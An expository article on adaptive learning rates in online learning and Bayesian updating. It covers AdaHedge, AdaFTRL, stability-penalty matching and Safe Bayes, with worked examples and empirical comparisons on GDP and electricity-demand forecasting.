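In the three-round example from the section on AdaHedge's rule, 1/eta rises from 0 to 0.721, then 0.841, then 0.933. Each increase, multiplied by ln 2, equals the mixability gap of the previous round.

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives AdaHedge in this way and compares it with an algorithm whose rate is proportional to 1/sqrt(S), where S is the sum of the squared largest losses so far. The two have almost the same worst-case bound. But S is only an upper bound on the stability term, so the algorithm that uses it lowers its rate even when its weights have stopped moving. The textbook's general tools also give a looser bound for AdaHedge than the specialised proof does. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 502 and 154 respectively.

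Orseau and Hutter (2021), in *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning*, show that a learner that balances the two terms of its regret bound as it goes loses at most a factor of 2 compared with using the best constant rate. Suppose the bound is q/eta_T plus a sum of terms that shrink as the rate falls, and the learner keeps q/eta equal to the sum so far. Let y be the value of q/eta at the best constant rate. Until the learner's q/eta reaches y, the sum is below y. After that, the learner's rate is lower than the best constant rate, so each round adds no more than it would have at that rate. The sum therefore never exceeds the whole bound for the best constant rate, and the regret is at most twice the sum. When the terms are proportional to the rate, as Hedge's approximately are, the factor is only sqrt(2).

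This argument lets the rate depend on the current round's losses. AdaHedge can use each gap only from the next round on, which adds smaller terms to its bound.

### AdaFTRL

Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Scale-Free Algorithms for Online Linear Optimization*, extended AdaHedge to other regularisers. The learner picks a point w from a bounded convex set and loses the inner product of w with a loss vector. The regulariser R is nonnegative and strongly convex, which means that its curvature never falls below some positive number. In round t, their algorithm AdaFTRL picks the point that minimises

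w · L + D_(t-1) R(w),

where L is the sum of the past loss vectors. Once the new loss vector arrives, the learner computes how much it raises the minimum of this expression, with D_(t-1) held fixed. That increase plays the part of the mix loss. The gap is the learner's own loss minus the increase, and adding it to D_(t-1) gives D_t.

The regret to any point u is at most (1 + R(u)) D_T. If R(w) = (ln K - H(w))/ln K, the algorithm is AdaHedge. R(u) is then at most 1, so the bound becomes AdaHedge's usual 2 D_T.

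For an example other than Hedge, suppose the set is the interval from -1 to 1 and R(w) = w^2/2. If every loss vector is 1, the learner starts at 0, loses nothing and has a gap of 1, since the best point would have lost -1. It then moves to -1 and stays there, so all later gaps are zero, D stays at 1, and the total regret is 1. If the loss vectors alternate between 1 and -1, the learner keeps moving, and after the first two rounds each gap is 1/(2 D_(t-1)). D then grows like sqrt(T). After 10,000 rounds, D and the regret are both about 100, and the guarantee is 150. Orabona and Pál prove that on a set of diameter d, every algorithm has some loss sequence with a regret of at least d/sqrt(8) times the square root of the summed squared lengths of the loss vectors, which is about 71 here.

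Like AdaHedge, AdaFTRL is scale-free, meaning that multiplying all the losses by a positive constant doesn't change its choices. No earlier FTRL algorithm except AdaHedge had this property, because the others needed an upper bound on the size of the losses, often implicit in the learning rate.

If f is a nonnegative regulariser with curvature at least 1 and maximum S, running AdaFTRL with R = f/(16 S) guarantees a regret of at most

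5.3 sqrt(S × (sum over t of the squared length of the loss vector)).

The theorem is valuable because it also applies to regularizers other than entropy. For entropy, S is ln K and the length of a loss vector is its largest entry, so the bound for ten experts and 10,000 rounds is 804.

AdaFTRL needs a bounded set, since a single gap can be as large as the set's diameter times the length of the loss vector. For unbounded sets, such as all possible parameters of a linear model, Orabona and Pál give a second algorithm, SOLO FTRL, which replaces D with the square root of the sum of the loss vectors' squared lengths. On an unbounded set, its bound has an extra term of order sqrt(T) times the length of the longest loss vector. The journal version, *Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016), makes SOLO FTRL the main algorithm and moves AdaFTRL to an appendix.

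### Choosing the rate as a game of its own

AdaFTRL sets the rate from the stability terms alone. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2024), in *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, ask what the best rule would be if the learner could also see the h_t. They drop the original problem and keep only the bound. In each round the learner sees z_t and h_t and picks beta_t, which may not be smaller than beta_(t-1). It then pays

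z_t/beta_t + (beta_t - beta_(t-1)) h_t.

Increasing beta by one unit in round t adds h_t to the regret bound but reduces the term z_s/beta_s in every later round s.

Let F be the total the learner pays, and F* the least it could have paid with the best sequence of rates, chosen with all the z_t and h_t known in advance. The competitive ratio is F/F*. Ito and colleagues propose making the two payments equal in every round:

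eta_1 z_1 = h_1/eta_1, and eta_t z_t = (1/eta_t - 1/eta_(t-1)) h_t for t >= 2.

The first equation gives eta_1 = sqrt(h_1/z_1). (The paper prints the fraction upside down at this point, which is the value of beta_1.) The second is a quadratic equation with the solution

eta_t = 2 eta_(t-1) / (1 + sqrt(1 + 4 eta_(t-1)^2 z_t/h_t)).

This rule is called stability-penalty matching. The next table applies it to five rounds of made-up numbers. The z_t are 0 in rounds 2 and 3, as they would be if all experts had the same loss, and h_t drops from 1 to 0.1 in round 4. The last two columns show stability plus penalty for a rate of 1/sqrt(t) and for the matching rule.

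| Round | z_t | h_t | Rate 1/sqrt(t) | Matching rate | Paid with 1/sqrt(t) | Paid with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 1 | 0 + 0.414 | 0 + 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.577 | 1 | 0 + 0.318 | 0 + 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.5 + 0.027 | 0.270 + 0.270 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.181 | 0.447 + 0.024 | 0.181 + 0.181 |
| Total | | | | | 3.73 | 2.90 |

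The fixed schedule adds to its total by lowering the rate in rounds 2 and 3, when this has no benefit, and hardly lowers it in rounds 4 and 5, when doing so would add little. The best sequence in hindsight has a total of 2.79, so the matching rule has a competitive ratio of 1.04 and the schedule has one of 1.34.

If the values are reversed, so that h_1 is 0.1 and every later h_t is 1, the matching rule's total is 1.75 and the best sequence's total is 1.10. The best sequence does better because it makes the inverse learning rate large in round 1, when h_t is small. The learner can't know in round 1 that it should do this.

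Rising prices are the only real obstacle. Call the penalties xi-approximately non-increasing if no h_t is more than xi times an earlier one, so that xi = 1 means they never rise. Ito and colleagues prove that the matching rule has a competitive ratio of at most 4 sqrt(xi), and that every rule has a ratio of at least

sqrt(xi) sqrt(T - 1)/(sqrt(T) + xi)

on some sequence. For xi = 100 and a million rounds, the two bounds are 40 and 9.1. If the penalties never rise, the matching rule is within a factor of 4 of the best sequence for games of any length.

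The lower bound comes from two games that look the same in round 1, where z_1 and h_1 are both 1. In both games, h_t rises to xi from round 2 on. In one game every later z_t is 0, and the learner should add one unit of regularization in round 1. In the other every later z_t is 1, and it should add about sqrt(T) units before h_t rises. The learner can't tell the games apart in round 1, so any choice it makes then is bad in one of them.

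For the upper bound, the rule implies that beta_t^2 is at least the sum of z_s/h_s over the rounds so far. The learner pays twice its stability terms, so F is at most

2 (sum over t of z_t / sqrt(z_1/h_1 + ... + z_t/h_t)).

Familiar schedules follow as special cases. If h_t is constant, beta_t grows like the square root of the summed z_t, as in AdaFTRL. If z_t and h_t are equal in every round, beta_t grows like sqrt(t), whatever their common value. This holds for Tsallis-INF, the bandit algorithm with the square-root regulariser, which is why it needs no data-dependent rate.

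### From the matching rule to both worlds

Even when the penalties rise, the expression for F has two upper bounds, both up to constant factors:

F <= sqrt(h_max (sum over t of z_t)) and F <= sqrt(ln T (sum over t of z_t h_t)).

The second comes from sorting the rounds into about ln T groups with similar h_t and bounding each group separately. (It also has a small remainder.) The first bound gives regret of order sqrt(T) on adversarial losses. The second gives the fast rate on random losses, provided that

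z_t h_t <= omega × (the learner's expected excess loss in round t)

for some constant omega. Summing this over the rounds turns the second bound into P_T <= sqrt(omega P_T ln T), up to a constant, so the pseudo-regret P_T is of order omega ln T. If an adversary corrupts the losses by C, the extra regret is of order sqrt(C omega ln T).

The condition holds for bandits with Tsallis entropy of any power alpha between 0 and 1. With two options, where the worse one has a small probability w, h_t is about w^alpha and z_t is about w^(1 - alpha), as in the previous section. Their product is about w, and the expected excess loss is Delta w. At alpha = 0.9 and w = 0.0001, z_t is 0.4 and h_t is 0.00025, so lowering the rate adds very little regret compared with what it removes. The matching rule therefore lowers the rate much faster than a 1/sqrt(t) schedule does.

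Rules that respond only to the penalty already used this for Shannon entropy. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes one that raises beta each round by about 1/sqrt(1 + the sum of the entropies so far). Once the weights concentrate, that sum nearly stops growing, so beta rises steadily and the rate falls like 1/t. According to Ito and colleagues, the worst-case bounds of earlier rules of this kind had an extra factor of order sqrt(ln T). The matching rule removes this factor, and was the first to give the optimal dependence on T for both random and worst-case losses with powers other than 1/2.

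For ordinary bandits, 1/2 remains a good choice. Other problems favour other powers. In a linear bandit problem with K options and d features, the regret is of order sqrt(BT) on adversarial losses and (B ln T)/Delta on random ones, where

B = d K^(1 - alpha) / (alpha (1 - alpha)).

For K = 1,000 options and ten features, B is 1,265 at alpha = 1/2 and 368 at alpha = 1 - 1/(4 ln K) ≈ 0.96.

Using the rule in a real algorithm runs into a circle. The learner needs h_t to choose the rate, but h_t depends on the weights, which depend on the rate. Ito and colleagues use the previous round's values instead:

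beta_t = beta_(t-1) + z_(t-1)/(beta_(t-1) h_(t-1)).

This works if h_t is never much larger than h_(t-1), which a second regulariser ensures when alpha is above 1/2. The learner then has to solve a convex optimisation problem in every round.

*Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) avoids that computation by adding random noise to the losses, as in the method with Fréchet noise from the previous section. The matching rule requires the probability of choosing each option, which this kind of method doesn't calculate. The paper substitutes the smaller of 1/(1 + eta × deficit)^alpha and 1/rank, where the deficit is how far an option's estimated total loss lies above the smallest, the rank is its place in the order of totals, and alpha now describes the noise. For example, an option in third place with eta × deficit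 = 9 gets 0.01 when alpha is 2. These substitutes need not add up to one. They depend on the learning rate, which in turn depends on them, so the method computes them with the previous round's rate. It has guarantees for both random and worst-case losses with Pareto noise of any shape above 1, where earlier proofs covered only shape 2.

### When looking costs something

In some problems the learner can't learn from its ordinary choices. It may incur a penalty for every loss it observes, or its choice may reveal only the losses of other options. If it uses n rounds to gather information, those rounds add about n to its regret. Its estimates are then off by about 1/sqrt(n), which adds about T/sqrt(n) over the rest of the T rounds. The sum n + T/sqrt(n) is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and the best worst-case regret in these problems is also of this order.

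Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, extend the matching rule to them. The learner explores with probability gamma_t in round t, which adds gamma_t to the regret. Less exploration makes the loss estimates noisier, so the stability term becomes z_t/(beta_t gamma_t). The two are equal when gamma_t = sqrt(z_t/beta_t), and they then add up to 2 sqrt(z_t/beta_t). Matching this sum with the penalty gives

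beta_t = beta_(t-1) + (1/h_t) (2 sqrt(z_t/beta_t) + u_t/beta_t).

The u_t term adds a little exploration to keep the loss estimates from becoming too large. In practice, the learner again uses the previous round's values on the right-hand side.

If z_t and h_t are always 1 and u_t is 0, beta_t grows like (3t)^(2/3). After 1,000 rounds it is about 208, the learner explores in 7% of rounds, and the bound is about 416. Orseau and Hutter had already obtained a rate of T^(2/3) by balancing terms, but with a constant penalty. Taking account of a falling h_t makes the fast rate on random data possible. That rate is of order (ln T)/Delta^2, compared with (ln T)/Delta for ordinary bandits, because the learner needs about (ln T)/Delta^2 observations and each one adds a fixed amount of regret.

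For K options and a price of c per observed loss, the regret including payments is of order

(c K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + sqrt(T ln K)

on adversarial losses and max{c, 1} K (ln K)(ln T)/Delta^2 on random ones. With ten options, a price of 1 and a gap of 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, both are about 30,000 after a million rounds. After a billion rounds they are 2.9 million and 48,000.

The general reduction of Dann, Wei and Zimmert from the previous section gives the same dependence on T for some of these problems, but it discards past observations whenever it restarts. The best power of Tsallis entropy here is 1 - 1/ln K, which makes it close to Shannon entropy.

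### One rate instead of many

All of these rules use a single rate that can only fall. The matching rule is competitive with the best sequence of falling rates for given z_t and h_t, but Ito and colleagues point out that in a real algorithm the rate itself influences these terms. For example, after a hard start AdaHedge can enter a feedback loop in which its low rate produces stability terms for which a low rate is nearly right. An algorithm can therefore have a good competitive ratio and still have far more regret than Follow-the-Leader would have had.

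AdaHedge sets its learning rate from the exact mixability gap, but the bandit versions use an upper bound on the stability term for z_t, so the rate is too low when that bound is loose. MetaGrad avoids this problem because its master algorithm compares its copies by their results. Using a single rate also means losing Squint's separate bound for each expert.

In return, the learner runs only one copy of the algorithm. The method in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* needs 15 copies for a game of 10,000 rounds, one for each restart interval, and updates all of them in every round.

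## What does this say about how fast a Bayesian should update?

A Bayesian who cares about log loss and predicts with the posterior-weighted average of all hypotheses should update at the rate Bayes' rule gives. Updating more slowly can work better when none of the hypotheses is true and the Bayesian has to act on a single hypothesis or cares about a different loss.

### Hedge with log loss is Bayes' rule

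Suppose each expert is a hypothesis that gives a probability to every possible outcome. Its log loss in a round is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 0.8 means a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 means a loss of 1.61. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so exp(-L_k) is the probability that hypothesis k gave to all the data so far, which is its likelihood. At a learning rate of 1, Hedge's weights are therefore

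w_k = likelihood_k / (sum over j of likelihood_j).

This is the Bayesian posterior for equal prior probabilities. Unequal priors enter as unequal starting weights.

The mix loss has a Bayesian meaning too. At a rate of 1, m_t is minus the logarithm of the probability that the weighted average of the hypotheses gave to the outcome. Over T rounds the mix losses add up to

M_T = -ln((1/K) × (sum over k of likelihood_k)),

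the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. For other losses and rates, van Erven and colleagues treat the total mix loss as a generalisation of this quantity.

At any other rate, the weights are proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to the power eta, which is called a tempered (or generalised) posterior. Suppose two hypotheses about a coin have equal prior probability, and the first puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. After three heads and one tail, the likelihoods are in the ratio 16 to 1, so the posterior probability of the first hypothesis is 94%. At a rate of 0.5, each toss counts as half a toss, so the ratio is 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%.

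### Why a rate of 1 needs no tuning

With log loss, the learner can predict with the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities instead of following one hypothesis at random. Its loss is then exactly the mix loss at rate 1, so the mixability gap is zero in every round and the regret is M_T - L_best. On any data this is at most ln K, or about 2.3 for ten hypotheses, however long the game lasts. A lower rate only weakens the guarantee, to (ln K)/eta, and at a rate above 1 the gap can be positive again.

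The gap returns even at rate 1 if the learner must commit to a single hypothesis. With equal weights on the two coins, a learner who picks one at random has an expected log loss of 0.916. The mixture, which gives heads a probability of 1/2, has a loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.223. Most other losses behave similarly, including the weighted-average loss that AdaHedge was designed for.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

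If we toss a fair coin 10,000 times and update on the same two hypotheses, the posterior usually ends up far from 50%, even though both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each toss multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 4, so the ratio depends on the difference between the number of heads and tails. In about 80% of runs, the odds end up above 2^50 to 1 in favour of one hypothesis.

The best predictor here is the equal mixture, which is a fair coin and matches the truth, although neither hypothesis does. When a set of hypotheses is not convex, meaning that it doesn't contain all its own mixtures, a mixture can lie closer to the truth than any member. The posterior can then predict well by staying spread over several bad hypotheses instead of concentrating on the best one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) trace the trouble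 Bayesian inference has with wrong models to this possibility, and they call the resulting advantage over the best single hypothesis hypercompression.

The posterior's log loss is still very good in such a case, because the ln K bound holds on any data. Problems arise when someone uses the posterior for another purpose, such as finding the best single hypothesis or keeping squared error low.

### The regression experiments

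Grünwald and van Ommen looked for this failure in ordinary linear regression. Each data point has 50 candidate predictors, drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. The learner averages over 51 nested models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, up to 50 predictors, with a prior that favours smaller models.

A fair coin decides whether each point is ordinary or "easy". At an easy point, all the predictors and the outcome are zero. Ordinary points have a noise variance of 1/20 and easy points have no noise, so the average variance is 1/40. All the models are wrong because they assume that the noise variance is the same everywhere. Even so, the model with four predictors, the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40 contains the true regression function. It has the lowest expected log loss and squared error of all the candidates,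 and it correctly predicts its own average squared error.

Standard Bayes shifted its weight to models with many useless predictors, even though the easy points lie exactly on the true regression line. Over roughly the first 100 points, its squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many, although they have no proof for regression. When they removed the easy points and set the noise variance to 1/40 throughout, standard Bayes worked very well with both 50 and 100 predictors.

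The large models do better because of their predictions at zero. Averaging over many uncertain coefficients gives a predictive distribution whose variance depends on the predictors, and at the easy points, which make up half the data, that variance is far below 1/40. This greatly reduces the log loss at those points. On the other half the predicted mean is off, but the resulting increase in log loss is smaller than the reduction at the easy points. After about 90 points in one run, standard Bayes was ahead of the best single model by more than 30 units of log loss. If the prior and the models were right, the probability of such a lead would be less than exp(-30).

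A lower learning rate fixed the problem. The mixability gap, summed over the first 100 points, rose sharply at a learning rate of about 0.5, and rates near 0.4 gave good predictions. The learner then needed about twice as many points to reach a given squared error as it did without the easy ones, as expected when half the data carry almost no information.

### Safe Bayes

Safe Bayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, finds such a rate from the data. It tries a grid of rates, which in these experiments ran from 1 down to 1/256 in steps of a factor of 2^(1/3). For each rate it goes through the data in order and does the following at each point:

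- compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points,
- draw a hypothesis from that posterior, in expectation, and record its log loss on the new point.

It then picks the rate with the smallest total, or the largest such rate if there is a tie. In most of the 30 runs, the chosen rate was close to 0.4.

The total is Hedge's loss at that rate, so it equals the total mix loss plus the total gap D_T. As the rate rises, the mix loss falls but the gap tends to grow, and Safe Bayes picks the rate that minimizes their sum. AdaHedge balances similar terms as the data come in, while Safe Bayes compares whole runs at different rates afterward.

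The method would not work if it scored the mixture instead of a random draw, because hypercompression makes the mixture's log loss lowest at rates close to 1, where squared error is highest. The usual Bayesian remedy, learning the rate like any other parameter, fails for the same reason. In a second set of experiments, which used all 50 predictors at once, the rate was equivalent to the penalty in ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. Choosing that penalty by maximum marginal likelihood gave very poor predictions. De Rooij and colleagues also warn that putting a prior on the learning rate can fail badly when every model is wrong.

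A theorem guarantees that, for independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average of Safe Bayes's successive posteriors concentrates on the best hypothesis if two conditions hold. The prior must give enough weight to hypotheses near the best one, and the probabilities that any two hypotheses give to the same outcome must never differ by more than a fixed factor. Normal distributions violate the second condition, so the theorem does not cover the regression experiments.

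It has no worst-case guarantee because it chooses the rate from past data and relies on future data being similar. An opponent could supply easy data until the learner settles on a rate of 1, let the losing expert catch up, and then alternate the losses. Regret at that rate would then grow in proportion to T.

*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the method to generalised linear models and includes an example with 200 observations, 100 predictors and a learning rate of 0.5.

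### Objections to tempering

The most direct objection is that a wrong model should be replaced, and that anyone who plotted the regression data would notice the pile of points at zero. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that their example is extreme and say nobody knows how often such failures occur in real data. They reply that many useful models are known to be wrong, such as those used in spam filters and data compression, and that a slower rate is a safeguard with little downside when one hypothesis in the set is good enough for the task.

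Tempering also loses some of the coherence of Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of two heads in a row equals the probability of the first times the updated probability of the second. With the two coin hypotheses, equal priors and a rate of 0.5, the joint probability is 0.34 but the product is 0.30, so a learner's forecast depends on whether it predicts the tosses together or one by one.

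A third difficulty is that the best rate depends on the purpose. For the regression data, a rate of 1 is best for compression and a rate of about 0.4 is best for low squared error. A standard Bayesian computes one posterior and uses it for every decision. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that the rate must vary with the purpose, because they hold that beliefs based on a wrong model are adequate only for some purposes.

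Simpler remedies sometimes work. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from a model fitted to the others, chose good rates when it scored them by squared error and bad ones when it scored them by log loss. Fixing the noise variance well above 1/40 also prevented the failure, because the predictive variance could not shrink at the easy points. Changing the prior mostly did not help, though one standard prior worked until the share of easy points increased.

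Even when the model is right, updating more slowly can do little harm or even help. In the ridge experiments, Safe Bayes usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 when the true coefficients were drawn from the prior, and lost little. When the true coefficients were much smaller than typical draws from the prior, it beat standard Bayes. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares Safe Bayes with other ways of choosing the rate.

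### An exact account of the regret

Safe Bayes and AdaHedge both rely on the summed gap. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, works out what makes up the rest of the regret when the rate changes. For any positive rates chosen in advance of each round, and any expert k, the regret to expert k is exactly

D_T + (effect of changing the rate) + ln(q_k/pi_k)/eta_T,

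where pi_k is the expert's starting weight and q_k is its weight after the last round, at the last rate. The final term measures how much the learner has found out about expert k. If M_t(eta) is again the total mix loss at a fixed rate eta, the middle term is the sum of M_t(eta_t) - M_t(eta_(t+1)) over all rounds but the last. It is never positive if the rate only falls.

In the three-round example with losses (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), AdaHedge's gaps add up to 0.647. Lowering the rate contributes -0.391. Expert 2's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.767, which contributes ln(0.767/0.5)/1.189, or 0.359. The three terms sum to the regret, 0.615. The proof of AdaHedge's bound drops the negative term and replaces the last one with (ln K)/eta_T, or 0.583.

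Splitting regret into three terms can show where it comes from. In Balsubramani's simulations with independent random losses, information about the best expert made up 86% of the terms' total size. When the leading expert kept changing, the summed gap made up 67%.

### The recommended schedule

Balsubramani divides each gap by the learning rate of its round and calls the sum of these ratios the intrinsic time. For low rates, each ratio is about half the variance of the losses under the learner's weights. If U is the intrinsic time before the current round, the recommended rate for equal starting weights is

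eta_t = min{1, sqrt(ln K / (2U))},

and it is 1 while U is zero. AdaHedge uses ln K / D_(t-1) and otherwise computes its weights in the same way. For losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

2 sqrt(2 U_T ln K) + ln K + 1/8,

where U_T is the intrinsic time after the last round. Since U_T is at most T/8, this is at most 154 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the same as AdaHedge's bound to the nearest unit. The cap of 1 means that, unlike AdaHedge, the schedule depends on the units of the losses.

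The table gives average regret over 12 simulations of 2,000 rounds with eight experts. The predictable losses follow a wave with random noise, and the mixed sequence alternates between random and adversarial blocks.

| Algorithm | Random losses | Predictable wave | Changing leader | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended schedule | 2.42 | 3.69 | 3.49 | 2.94 |
| AdaHedge | 0.93 | 2.04 | 2.75 | 1.49 |
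| NormalHedge | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.66 | 1.21 |
| Squint | 10.5 | 41.6 | 11.8 | 13.3 |

AdaHedge beat the recommended schedule on all four. The cap explains much of the difference on easy data. Without it, the same schedule settled at a rate of about 3.5 on random losses. Squint's rates never exceed 1/2, and that limit hurt it more than the cap hurt the schedule.

A second method in the paper updates the current weights, as the mirror-descent variant of Hedge does, and is meant for data where the leader changes. Its regret was 3.30 on the data with a changing leader. On random losses its regret was 481, because it put nearly all its weight on an expert that was no longer the best.

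On real data the results were closer. Balsubramani treated individual stocks or stock indices as experts in five historical datasets and removed the cap. The schedule then had lower regret than AdaHedge on three datasets and slightly higher regret on the other two. Its largest gain was on the Dow Jones data, where its regret was 0.000475 per period against AdaHedge's 0.000532. On 45,000 rounds of electricity price data, where eight experts predicted whether the price would rise or fall, regret was 2.14 for NormalHedge, 3.09 for AdaHedge, 3.69 for the recommended schedule and 12.7 for Squint. These results give no reason to replace AdaHedge with the new schedule, and the exact split works with either.

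### What carries over to a reasoner

The oldest result is also the strongest for a reasoner. Someone who gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,000 and predicts with the full Bayesian mixture will have a total log loss at most 6.9 higher than that hypothesis's, on any data and for any length of time, even if none of the hypotheses is true.

It also doesn't show whether the posterior probabilities are right. In the fair-coin example, the mixture's loss is never more than 0.69 above that of the better hypothesis, yet the posterior becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis. Doing about as well as the best hypothesis can also be a modest achievement. Balsubramani used four small language models as experts on 50,000 tokens of text. Hedge with the recommended schedule had almost the same loss per token as the best single model, 3.149, while a plain average of the four models' probabilities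 had a loss of 2.47.

AdaHedge's weights are even harder to read as degrees of belief. If every observation arrives twice, all log losses double. A Bayesian's odds are then squared, as they should be if the repeats are independent evidence, but AdaHedge's weights stay the same because they do not depend on the units of the losses, even though log loss has a natural unit.

The summed gap is still useful to a Bayesian as a warning. In the coin example at a rate of 1, its expected value stays below 0.8 forever if one of the two hypotheses is true, but reaches about 55 after 10,000 tosses if the coin is fair and both are false. Grünwald and van Ommen prove a general version of this bound for countably many hypotheses, under conditions on the prior and a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ. A Bayesian who believes the model should expect the sum to grow only like a power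 of ln T, so a much larger sum is evidence that every hypothesis is wrong, though it doesn't identify the true one.

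## How do these algorithms perform on real data?

On real data, AdaHedge and other self-tuning rules usually beat a simple average of the experts. Learning rates taken directly from worst-case theory often do no better than that average because they are far too low. The evidence comes from a few studies, mostly about electricity demand or economic growth, and few of them test AdaHedge itself. In several studies, the choice of experts mattered more than the rule for weighting them.

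### A thousand models of economic growth

Ballarin and colleagues forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. Their experts are echo state networks, which are recurrent neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training fits only the output layer. The networks take 33 economic and financial indicators as input, and their training data end in 2007. The study combines four network designs with four ways of varying the networks within a pool, which gives 16 pools of 1,000 experts. The networks in every pool differ in their random connections, and in some pools they also differ in how quickly they forget or in the ridge penalty that shrinks their output weights.

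The table gives the mean squared error relative to a forecast that always equals the average growth of the training period.

| Rule | Average over 16 pools | Best pool | Worst pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHedge | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.711 |
| Follow-the-Leader (FTL) | 0.625 | 0.465 | 0.907 |
| Decreasing Hedge | 0.668 | 0.558 | 0.846 |
| Constant Hedge | 0.683 | 0.588 | 0.839 |
| Weights from the last four errors | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.915 |
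| Simple average | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.918 |

AdaHedge and FTL each had the lowest error in eight of the 16 pools. In every pool, AdaHedge beat the simple average, both other versions of Hedge, and an autoregression, which predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth and scored 0.758. The simple average beat the autoregression in only four pools.

FTL was less reliable. It won all four pools in which only the random connections differed, but AdaHedge won six of the eight pools with varied penalties, and FTL did worse than the simple average in two of those eight. When the networks used only nine indicators, FTL won 11 pools and AdaHedge won five.

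All of these comparisons use the same 48 quarters, so they are not independent. To check that the results did not depend on a lucky draw of networks, Ballarin and colleagues drew 100 new pools for each of the 16 set-ups. They compared each rule with the single network that cross-validation on earlier data would have chosen. AdaHedge's average error was lower than that network's in every set-up, by between 2% and 30%, though in one set-up it was lower in only half of the pools. These tests still used the same 48 quarters, which begin with the financial crisis.

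Theory explains little of this success. With 1,000 experts, 48 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, AdaHedge's worst-case regret bound is 29, while no learner's regret could exceed 48. The bounds based on the suboptimality gap don't help either, because many of the networks performed almost equally well and the gap was probably tiny. Small gaps did little visible harm. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal models adds little loss. The learner also averages forecasts, and because squared error is convex, an average can have a smaller error than any of the models in it.

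The weights behaved very differently from pool to pool. In one, AdaHedge had more than 80% of its weight on five networks soon after the crisis. In another, the weights stayed almost equal until 2010 and never settled. The relative errors in these two pools were 0.530 and 0.557.

### Why the theoretical rates are too low

The two rules that did best in the GDP study have no constant to set. For decreasing Hedge, Ballarin and colleagues replaced the theoretical constant of 2 with 10,000 because the losses were so small. GDP growth is a difference of logarithms, so an error of half a percentage point is a squared loss of 0.000025. With a constant of 2, a model with twice the best model's total loss would still have had about 99.9% of the best model's weight after 48 quarters. Because the constant depends on the units, it also needs adjusting whenever the loss changes. When the study capped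 the largest squared errors and rescaled the constants to match, the errors of constant and decreasing Hedge rose in all 16 pools, by up to 9%. AdaHedge's error changed by at most 4% in either direction.

The same problem appears in an older and more systematic comparison, *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012), which combined 35 forecasts of Slovakian electricity demand between 11:00 and 12:00 on 1,095 days. Demand never exceeded 1,020 megawatts, so the theory has to allow for squared errors of about a million, but actual squared errors were around 900. The theoretical learning rate was therefore 0.00000008, and the best fixed rate in hindsight was 50 times higher. At the theoretical rate, an expert with a root mean squared error of 35 would have ended the three years with 97% as much weight as one with an error of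 30.4.

Choosing the rate from past data worked much better. The method runs Hedge at every rate on a grid and makes each new forecast with the rate that has had the smallest total loss so far. It is Follow-the-Leader with learning rates as the experts, and it has no worst-case guarantee.

A second change, the gradient trick, helped even more. Hedge scores each expert separately, but a mixture of forecasts can be better than any of them. Suppose demand is 100 and two experts forecast 90 and 110. Their squared errors are equal, so Hedge doesn't change their weights, even if 80% of the weight is on the second expert and the combined forecast is 106. The gradient trick replaces each expert's loss with its forecast times the slope of the squared error at the combined forecast. The slope is 12 here, so the losses are 1,080 and 1,320, and weight moves to the first expert until the two errors cancel.

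The table below gives the root mean squared errors on the Slovakian data. The best single expert, the best fixed mixture and the benchmark in the last row all require hindsight.

| Method | Error in megawatts |
|---|---|
| Hedge at the theoretical rate | about 31.2 |
| Equal weights | 31.1 |
| Hedge, rate chosen on past data | 30.7 |
| Best single expert | 30.4 |
| Best fixed mixture | 29.2 |
| Hedge with the gradient trick, rate chosen on past data | 28.4 |
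| Fixed share, parameters chosen on past data | 27.8 |
| Best sequence of experts with at most 50 switches | 23.1 |

The pattern was the same on the French data, which had 24 experts and 15,360 half-hourly values. The theoretical learning rate gave an error of 0.724 gigawatts, the same as equal weights. Using the gradient trick with the best learning rate in hindsight reduced the error to 0.63 gigawatts.

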